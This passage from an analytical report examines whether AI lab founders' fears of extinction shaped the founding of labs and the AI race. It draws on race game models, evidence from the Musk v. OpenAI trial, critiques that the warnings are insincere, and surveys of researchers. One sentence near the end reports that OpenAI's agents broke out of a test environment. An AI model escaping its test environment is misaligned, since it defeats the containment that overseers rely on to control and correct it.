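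The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

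Suppose none of n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a win is now more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. When this loss equals the gain, at s = µ/(en), no team can benefit by changing its choice alone. If that formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

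With two teams and µ set to 1, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster | Each team's expected payoff | Payoff if both chose complete safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, both teams would double their payoff if both chose complete safety, but each would have a reason to deviate. If one team cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 60%, and its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. Its rival would then have a reason to cut too. With an enmity of 0.5, the same cut would lower the team's payoff from 0.75 to 0.74, so the team would not make it.

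Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous, which matters for labs founded out of distrust. With enmity held at 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, three each choose a safety level of 0.67, and five each choose 0.4. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those developers towards speed.

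More information can make disaster more likely. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. Today's labs publish test scores for most of their models, so their situation is closer to these informed cases than to the uninformed case in the table.

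### Fear of disaster and fear of rivals

In the model, fear of extinction and fear of rivals also have opposite effects. Enmity is what a team loses when a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. If two founders each value their own win at 100, a rival's safe win at 25 and a disaster at 0, their enmity is 75/100, or 0.75, and they choose a safety level of 0.67. If both come to dread disaster more and value it at −50, their enmity falls to 75/150, or 0.5, and they choose complete safety.

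Greater fear of extinction therefore makes the race safer if nothing else changes. Brockman expressed this attitude in a January 2018 email to Musk: "It doesn’t matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Fear makes the race more dangerous only if the people who feel it also become more opposed to their rivals' success, by enough to outweigh their greater fear of disaster.

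Founders might also underestimate their rivals' care. For example, a founder with no enmity might have an AI with a 90% chance of being safe, but think a rival's AI has only a 50% chance. Winning would then seem to raise the chance of safe AI by 40 percentage points, and the founder may think it is worth giving up some safety to win. Two founders can each believe they are the more careful one, but at most one of them is right. This misjudgement fits the history of the labs better than pure hostility does, since the founders usually said that their rivals would be careless or would abuse their power.

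### How well the model fits the labs

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and the race then ends. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their models at the same time, and the runner-up can earn a lot. The assumption fits better if the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, as some founders have feared. Even then, the winner might not gain. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race almost the same payoff as Armstrong and colleagues do, and argues that self-interest could still lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

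The model also treats the race as a single choice, but labs can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

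These firms care only about profit, so their restraint does not require fear for humanity. Fudenberg and Koh add that concern for the wider harm would make a slowdown easier to sustain. This implies that in a continuing race, worried founders should be more willing to slow down than unworried ones, contrary to the claim that fear speeds the race. A slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for a while, because a firm that breaks it can then build a bigger lead before the others respond.

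*Racing to Ruin* gives more support to the critics of worried founders. In its model, two firms can stop only permanently, and each would rather stop if the other did. Each also suspects that its rival may be the kind of firm that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, although neither wants to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the lesson to be "trust, but verify" and compared the checks that labs would need with those of nuclear arms control (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). A founder who fears AI but regards every rival as reckless would not help much, since a slowdown in this model depends on trust.

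The third assumption is that safety work always slows a lab down. This describes a long test that delays a release, but it describes some research poorly. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT more useful as well as better behaved. A lab may therefore do such work even in a fierce race. But if safety research leads to better products, it may attract more investment and more competitors.

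### Would labs without worried founders have raced anyway?

Large companies were competing for AI researchers well before OpenAI existed, so worried founders did not create the competition in AI. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million, according to the investigation that ABS News Service republished. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind and then hired LeCun to start its own lab. By Sutskever's estimate, Google Brain had more than 150 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in 2017. That same year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

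But hiring people to improve image recognition is different from racing to build AGI. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, reportedly in part because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Google then hurried out its own, Bard. According to VandeHei's digest, Hassabis was forced into a race he didn't want. Worried founders therefore probably brought the race to AGI forward, though nobody can say by how many years. Competition better explains why the race has continued, since companies without such founders, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have joined it.

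Internal records of why a lab hurried a launch could help distinguish the two accounts. If competition decides, staff should mostly cite customers, money and market share, but if fear of rivals decides, they should also discuss who could be trusted with AGI. The emails from 2015 to 2018 contain both kinds of reason. Distrust of Google is prominent in Altman's first proposal, while the discussions of 2017 and 2018 are mostly about the cost of keeping up with it.

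A lab's reactions to different rivals would be better evidence of what drives the race than its leaders' words. If distrust drives it, Anthropic should speed up more when OpenAI gets ahead than when an equally strong lab it trusts does. If competition drives it, only the threat to Anthropic's business should matter. Researchers could also compare labs that worry about existential risk with labs that don't, where both are equally far behind and equally well funded. If competition is the cause, both groups should cut their safety work by similar amounts. If fear speeds the race, the worried labs should cut more when they distrust the leading lab.

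The clearest test would be to offer labs a slowdown that outsiders could verify. Labs that were racing only because their competitors were should accept. Founders who distrusted their rivals' judgement might still refuse if the agreement left one of those rivals in the lead.

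## Whether founders meant their warnings

Founders' fear of extinction can have led them to create the labs, or sped up the race between them, only if it is sincere. Many critics doubt that it is. Others think its sincerity hardly matters, because such warnings are so useful to AI companies that their leaders would repeat them anyway. These doubts drew new attention in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman both said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both of their companies hoped to sell shares to the public, and midterm elections were weeks away. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that these circumstances may explain what the companies had to gain.

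### The charge against the warnings

The simplest accusation is that the warnings are advertising. Alexander, who rejects this accusation, summarizes its reasoning: if AI is smart enough to kill everyone, it must be smart enough for a customer's business. Investors and recruits may be as important an audience as customers. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low and appealed to the lab's goal of benefiting humanity. In a January 2018 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Brockman called the "moral high ground" the lab's biggest tool and listed doing more safety work as one way to keep it.

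Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the public was once again discussing existential risk while neglecting current dangers, such as military AI systems that help kill people. Companies might also prefer to avoid discussing surveillance, hacking and the environmental effects of data centres. A chief executive can discuss a future catastrophe without admitting liability for anything the company has already done.

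The most common charge is regulatory capture. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Capture could work through compliance costs. If a law required tests and audits costing $50 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.25% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend half. Frightened lawmakers might pass such a law, making it harder for the large lab's rivals to catch up.

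Rules could also stop rivals from giving their models away. A paper on the politics of open AI, quoted in a reader's comment under *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, describes Microsoft benefiting from two apparently opposite campaigns. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, wanted lawmakers to exempt open-source AI, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that models above a certain level of capability should not be open. Microsoft profits from both open-source programmers and OpenAI's closed models. Matthew Petti argues more broadly in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

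The remedies founders propose add to the suspicion that they don't mean their warnings. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Other sceptics point out that founders usually propose more AI research as the answer to dangerous AI, and that their own companies would carry it out.

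Warnings can serve a company's interests even when its founder believes them. A chief executive can choose to say the true things that help the company. If warnings attract recruits and steer lawmakers towards rules the company can afford, a sincere founder has good reason to keep repeating them. Companies whose founders happen to hold a useful belief may also grow faster than others. On this argument, talk of extinction is prominent because it helps the companies, and the founders' sincerity does very little to explain that prominence.

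### Testing the charge against other companies

If talk of extinction reliably helped AI companies, the heads of the richest ones should talk about it too. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected their statements for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in December 2024 and found that they mostly played the risk down. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction by an interviewer, avoided the question and called for regulation. Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

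In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI, so he evidently expected the warnings to hurt his company.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but it doesn't rule out the narrower charge against particular labs. Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI developer and would lose money in a slowdown. A young lab with few customers has more to gain from seeming important, and a lab that is already ahead has more to gain from rules that hinder newcomers.

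Companies' reactions to specific bills are a better test of the charge that they want regulation to keep out small rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of very large models. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. A company that wanted to keep out small rivals would therefore have had little reason to support the bill, while one that feared its own models would have had some reason to. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

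OpenAI's opposition fits another suspicion, that its leaders call for regulation in general but resist each specific law that might pass. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Altman urged the Senate in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Anthropic instead asked for amendments to the California bill and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Either fear of AI or a desire for regulatory capture could explain Anthropic's behavior.

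Regulatory capture also requires cooperative regulators, and Anthropic has not had them. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* observes that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. Still, Anthropic may have attempted capture and failed, or it may be waiting for another administration.

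Surveys of researchers show that people with no lab to promote also worry about existential risk. Alexander points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn the public and put the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. These cases show that AI companies did not invent the fear, but they can't show that Altman or Musk shares it.

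### What the founders said before they had labs

Alexander relies heavily on the argument that the founders gave their warnings before they had companies to promote, but the record of these early warnings is much fuller for some founders than for others.

Legg made the earliest clear statement. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly an attempt to define intelligence mathematically. In its closing pages, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of great prosperity. In June 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old, Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

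There is less early evidence of concern from Hassabis than from Legg. His warning to Musk that machines might follow people to Mars came after DeepMind was founded. The remarks by Hassabis and Legg collected by the Future of Life Institute date from 2023, the year both signed a public statement on extinction risk, or later. Hassabis may have worried as early as Legg did, since they chose to start a company together, but DeepMind counts among the labs with worried founders only because of Legg.

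Amodei's first known discussion of the subject was on 27 October 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to make superhuman AI safe, had invited three outsiders to discuss its strategy: Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student; and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. They spoke with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, and the published transcript is 62 pages long. Taking part shows that Amodei took the problem seriously when he had no job in technology and no product to sell, though it did not commit him to MIRI's view that disaster was the likely result.

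Amodei's later statements were consistent with this. In a July 2017 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, which Alexander quotes, Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team was so far just him and Christiano, and that a third person was about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He was already working for an AI lab, but did not found one until more than three years later.

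In his February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. He explained that it need not be evil, since it might not care about people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. In a second post, in March, he thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Three of the five people in the 2013 conversation had therefore helped with Altman's warning, so his statement and Amodei's are not fully independent evidence.

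Musk gave his best-known warnings in 2014. In August he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an MIT audience that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat". At the 2026 trial, Musk said he had also met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever described the meeting that way. The 2014 warnings were public, so they can be verified without relying on Musk's memory.

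The trial evidence shows that Sutskever was talking about existential risk before he signed the public statement in 2023. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes from a September 2017 phone call in which he suggested that the mission of a new company should be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". He said this in private, almost seven years before Safe Superintelligence began.

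Legg and Amodei provide the best evidence of sincerity, because neither had a lab or investors when he first raised the subject. Altman and Musk were already famous technology investors who might have benefited from a dramatic warning in other ways. Musk's warnings also gave Altman a reason to stress the danger when he later asked Musk for money, although Altman's post came three months before his first email about a new lab. The dates show that the founders did not make up the fear to sell a product, but some may have kept talking about it because it proved useful.

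### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and made the founders' private messages and notes public. These are valuable because people usually write more frankly when they don't expect publication, but each side chose the passages that helped it.

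Worries about safety appear in the founding emails from the start. On 24 June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He had also been preparing a public letter on regulating AI, but suggested releasing it only once the lab was under way.

In January 2016, someone whose name OpenAI has blacked out warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that the lab could become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. The founders took seriously the possibility of sudden, uncontrolled progress here, while defending openness partly as a way to hire people.

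In 2017 the founders mostly discussed money and control. They were considering a for-profit company to pay for the computers they needed. On the September call in which Sutskever mentioned existential risk, Musk said that the founders had to tell the story properly and "not lose moral high ground". OpenAI writes that Musk wanted majority ownership, said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the point about the children in his testimony.

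OpenAI describes this as a demand for absolute control. Musk's own email of 13 September is milder, saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as new directors joined, leaving him with about 25% of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman did not trust that promise. In an email of 20 September, they also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from objecting to Musk's terms sooner.

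Brockman's private journal became the most quoted evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would ruin the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". On 6 November he considered whether to tell Musk that OpenAI was committed to remaining a nonprofit. He wrote that if it became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

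The two sides read the November entry differently. Fortune says that Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that day that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI denies that anyone told Musk they had accepted his terms, and published longer extracts in which Brockman called it wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" and convert it without Musk. The longer extracts make Brockman look more scrupulous, but the question about the billion dollars remains. At the trial, Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal and disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

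The journal is good evidence that Brockman cared about money, but much weaker evidence about whether he feared AI. Four months after wondering how to reach a billion dollars, he told Musk that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and he could have been sincere both times.

Musk testified that he could have founded OpenAI as an ordinary company but "deliberately chose this" for the public good. Yet in November 2015 he had told Altman that a standard corporation alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. Through his questions, Savitt implied that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge, as Axios put it. Savitt did not dispute that AI was dangerous. With the jury out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite these risks, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks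 to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, and nobody asked it to decide whether they or Musk truly feared AI. The judge had told the lawyers at the start that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

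### How OpenAI's leaders differed

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). In the magazine's account of OpenAI in 2017, people at the lab responded very differently to the same danger.

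Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, wanted the proposed coalition of labs to eventually work with an international body like NATO so that people would use AI safely. About nine years later, Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman had cared more about raising money and winning. This is a late recollection, but it fits the journal, in which Brockman was also thinking about money in 2017.

Hedley also described a fundraising idea that staff called the "countries plan". *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the New Yorker's account of it. Executives discussed getting the world's governments to bid for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund the lab because refusing would be "kind of dangerous". Hedley was appalled that the bidders might include Vladimir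 Putin. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, though the magazine cites documents from the time and several participants.

The magazine also reports that in the summer of 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." Altman does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. If the two accounts are accurate, OpenAI's leaders were willing to use fear to raise money, as the sceptics say. However, both pitches appealed to fear of rival countries, and OpenAI's leaders made them in private.

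Amodei seems to have pressed for safety in private as well. Before OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the charter clause that committed OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and help it instead. He then found that the draft contract let Microsoft block a merger with such a rival. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision was there, so Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman does not remember this. Arguing privately with his own employer would have done little to promote the lab, and the clause would have limited how hard it could race. But the story comes largely from Amodei's notes, and he now runs OpenAI's main rival.

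These disagreements make it misleading to ask whether "OpenAI" meant its warnings. Alexander describes a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, and says Brockman usually won. A lab can therefore have a sincere founder and still follow the wishes of a colleague who worries less or cares more about winning.

### How the public warnings changed

The founders' public tone has changed several times since their first warnings. Lovely and the Future of Life Institute together record most of the statements up to 2025, and ABC News covers the renewed warnings of 2026.

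| Period | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, up to July | Speaks of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case and asks the Senate for licensing | Warns Congress that AI could help people create bioweapons within two to three years |
| Late 2023 and 2024 | Says "I think it's going to be great", and describes a coming "Intelligence Age" without mentioning extinction | Publishes a 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could be |
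| 2025 | Says that living through the arrival of superintelligence will feel "impressive but manageable" | Warns of threats to millions of lives and of the loss of half of entry-level office jobs |
| September 2026 | Says that the leading models are dangerous and need outside testing | Gives the same warning and calls for a slower pace |

Altman's tone softened the most. Lovely attributes this to new pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that Altman's opinion may have changed as he watched AI develop. Mowshowitz is harsher in *OpenAI #16*, saying that Altman played the risks up or down depending on which was useful. Still, he thinks Altman may have been candid for longer than was good for the business.

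Amodei's change was smaller. He wrote his hopeful October 2024 essay partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", and within a few months he was again warning of mass unemployment and large-scale loss of life. Musk's warnings barely softened. In October 2024, while xAI was competing for investors' money, he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%, and in September 2026 he called the danger "very significant", as Legum reports. Hassabis and Legg of Google DeepMind warned publicly more often after 2023, although the Future of Life Institute notes that Google's own leadership does not discuss extreme risks.

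Altman's public statements about AI became more cheerful in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI was raising record sums. This is evidence against the claim that founders' warnings were mainly advertising for investors, because then the most alarming ones should have come when founders needed the most money. The change fits a simpler commercial explanation, that a company with customers and lobbyists has more to lose from frightening people than a small research lab does, so it is also evidence that business interests influence what founders say.

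The founders' darker tone in 2026 is harder to interpret. Sceptics point out that both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. But OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test environment two months earlier, and Coxon's resignation had just drawn worldwide attention to the danger. Founders therefore had reason to speak up that month whether they were worried or acting out of self-interest. What Altman and Amodei say after the share sales, or when warnings become unpopular again, would be better evidence of what they believe.

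### Why a sincere founder might still race

The evidence suggests that Altman, Amodei, Legg, Musk and Sutskever were sincere, at least when each first spoke of the danger. An employee at a leading AI company wrote to Lovely that, for founders in general, "usually it's quite a genuine concern". That employee had an obvious interest in saying so, but early statements such as Amodei's in 2013 came from people with nothing to gain.

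Even a sincere fear may have little influence on a founder's decisions, because a person can believe that a technology is very dangerous and also want to become rich, famous or powerful by building it. In June 2015, while helping to set up OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, but it fits what he did next.

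A founder who is confident that his lab will soon solve safety does not need to choose between caution and winning. In January 2018, Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. This prediction was far too optimistic. In November 2025, OpenAI was still saying that nobody should release superintelligent systems without a reliable way to control them, and that this would take more technical work.

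Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related point about the labs' defenders in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering plan with one that Alexander wants to keep possible. Under the second plan, responsible companies would build powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin finds Alexander's tone much wiser and more careful, but argues that the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing", because in both, people who consider themselves the good side speed up to have time to do good later.

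Alexander's supporters can answer that a worried founder's plan differs from an ambitious founder's in the final step, when the leading company is supposed to stop and use its lead to work on safety. An ambitious founder would probably keep going. But until a lab reaches that point, both founders hire the same researchers and buy the same chips, so outsiders can't tell them apart by how fast they build.

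## Whether belief explains which labs were founded and where

For sincere fear of AI to help explain which labs were founded, founders must have felt it more often than other people who could have started a lab. Five of the twelve labs compared here had a worried founder. Whether that is a high share depends on how common the worry was among AI researchers. Surveys can be read as showing that half of them were worried or that hardly any were, because the surveys asked very different questions about the risk.

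### How many AI researchers worry

In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Alexander says that most of them were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in the previous round, in October 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Five labs out of twelve is about the proportion these surveys would predict for researchers in general.

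The typical answer in 2023 was much lower than 10%. For one wording of the question, the median was 5%, while a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the survey attracted mainly alarmed people, though the views of researchers who did not respond are unknown.

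Self-selection can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked almost the same question before a discussion of the risk, gave a median estimate of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports far less concern. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4% were about aligning or controlling AI, which may be the same worry expressed more mildly.

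Both results can be right, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues asked everyone for a number, including people who had never thought about extinction, while the UCL team recorded whatever worry came to mind. The UCL question is closer to how this report counts founders as worried, since most of them raised the subject themselves. Few researchers go as far as Legg and Altman, who each ranked AI as the greatest danger, or probably the greatest.

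Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the same people can sound worried or unworried depending on the statement they are shown. Of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and the sample included fellows of an AI safety programme, so the survey is better evidence of how these opinions relate to each other than of how common they are.

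### Opinion when the first labs began

Surveys from 2023 and 2024 are a reasonable comparison for xAI and Safe Superintelligence, but DeepMind and OpenAI began in a different climate.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. Of the 123 voters, 50 thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 expected this to take more than half a century. Someone who held either view had little reason to fear AGI or to start a company to build it.

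Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, after DeepMind was founded and before OpenAI was. They asked four groups to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| | AGI conference | Philosophy of AI conference | Greek AI association | Most-cited AI authors |
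|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 72 of 111 | 43 of 88 | 26 of 250 | 29 of 100 |
| Average chance of existential catastrophe | 24% | 18% | 6% | 8% |
| Average chance of an extremely good outcome | 28% | 17% | 31% | 20% |
| Median year by which such machines are as likely as not | 2040 | 2048 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | 90% | 60% | 55% | 50% |

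The most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average. We can't tell from this average how many of them were worried, because everyone might have answered 8%, or one in ten might have answered 80% and the rest 0%. Any figure for the share of researchers who feared extinction when the first labs began is therefore a guess, and how much belief seems to explain the labs' founding depends on that guess.

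The share of potential founders who held the fear matters more because the coding rule counts a lab as worried if even one founder was. If one in ten held it, a random team of three, the size of DeepMind's, would have a 27% chance of including at least one worried person, and a random team of eleven, roughly the size of OpenAI's, would have a 69% chance. The chance that both labs would count as worried would be about 19%. If only 3% of potential founders held the fear, that chance would fall to about 2.5%.

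Founders choose one another, so a founding team is not a random sample. At OpenAI, the founders worried about existential risk were Altman, who proposed the lab, and Musk, its most prominent backer. Neither was an AI researcher, so it might be better to compare them with technology investors and executives in 2015, whom nobody seems to have surveyed. Among those with a recorded opinion, Zuckerberg and Bezos both dismissed the worry within a few years of OpenAI's founding.

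People worried about existential risk were probably over-represented among the founders of the first two labs. This is harder to judge for Anthropic because its founders came from OpenAI, where concern about safety was already more common than in most of the field. There is little sign that worried people were over-represented among the founders of the labs started in 2023 and 2024.

### Expecting AGI and fearing it

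Even if worried people were clearly overrepresented among founders, that would not prove that worry made them start labs. An early conviction that AGI was possible might have caused both the worry and the decision to start a lab.

Müller and Bostrom's results fit this account fairly well. People at the AGI conference expected human-level machines ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, and were much more confident that superintelligence would follow. They gave higher chances to both catastrophe and an extremely good outcome, which together made up 52% of their estimates, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors. Members of the Greek association are a partial exception, since they were the most hopeful group and the least afraid.

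The comparison may be skewed because Müller and Bostrom had hosted the AGI conference in Oxford alongside a second conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. The people who came may have been more interested in those risks than AGI researchers elsewhere were.

Hassabis was convinced that DeepMind would succeed. In *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026), he recalls that DeepMind "planned for success even back in 2010, which seems crazy, because nothing was working". Such confidence could lead someone to found a lab even if they had no fear of extinction.

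Larry Page is the best-known example of someone who was convinced AI would be powerful but did not fear it. He did not found a lab, but Google bought DeepMind while he was chief executive and then paid for years of expensive research, so conviction without fear was evidently enough to buy and fund one. But the evidence of what Page thought comes mostly from Musk and others who heard the two argue, and Page has said very little in public.

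More recently, Zuckerberg has been spending heavily to build superintelligence, which he expects to arrive, without sharing the other American leaders' fear of losing control of it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he argued in an August 2026 essay that the danger is concentration of power and the remedy is a personal superintelligence for billions of people.

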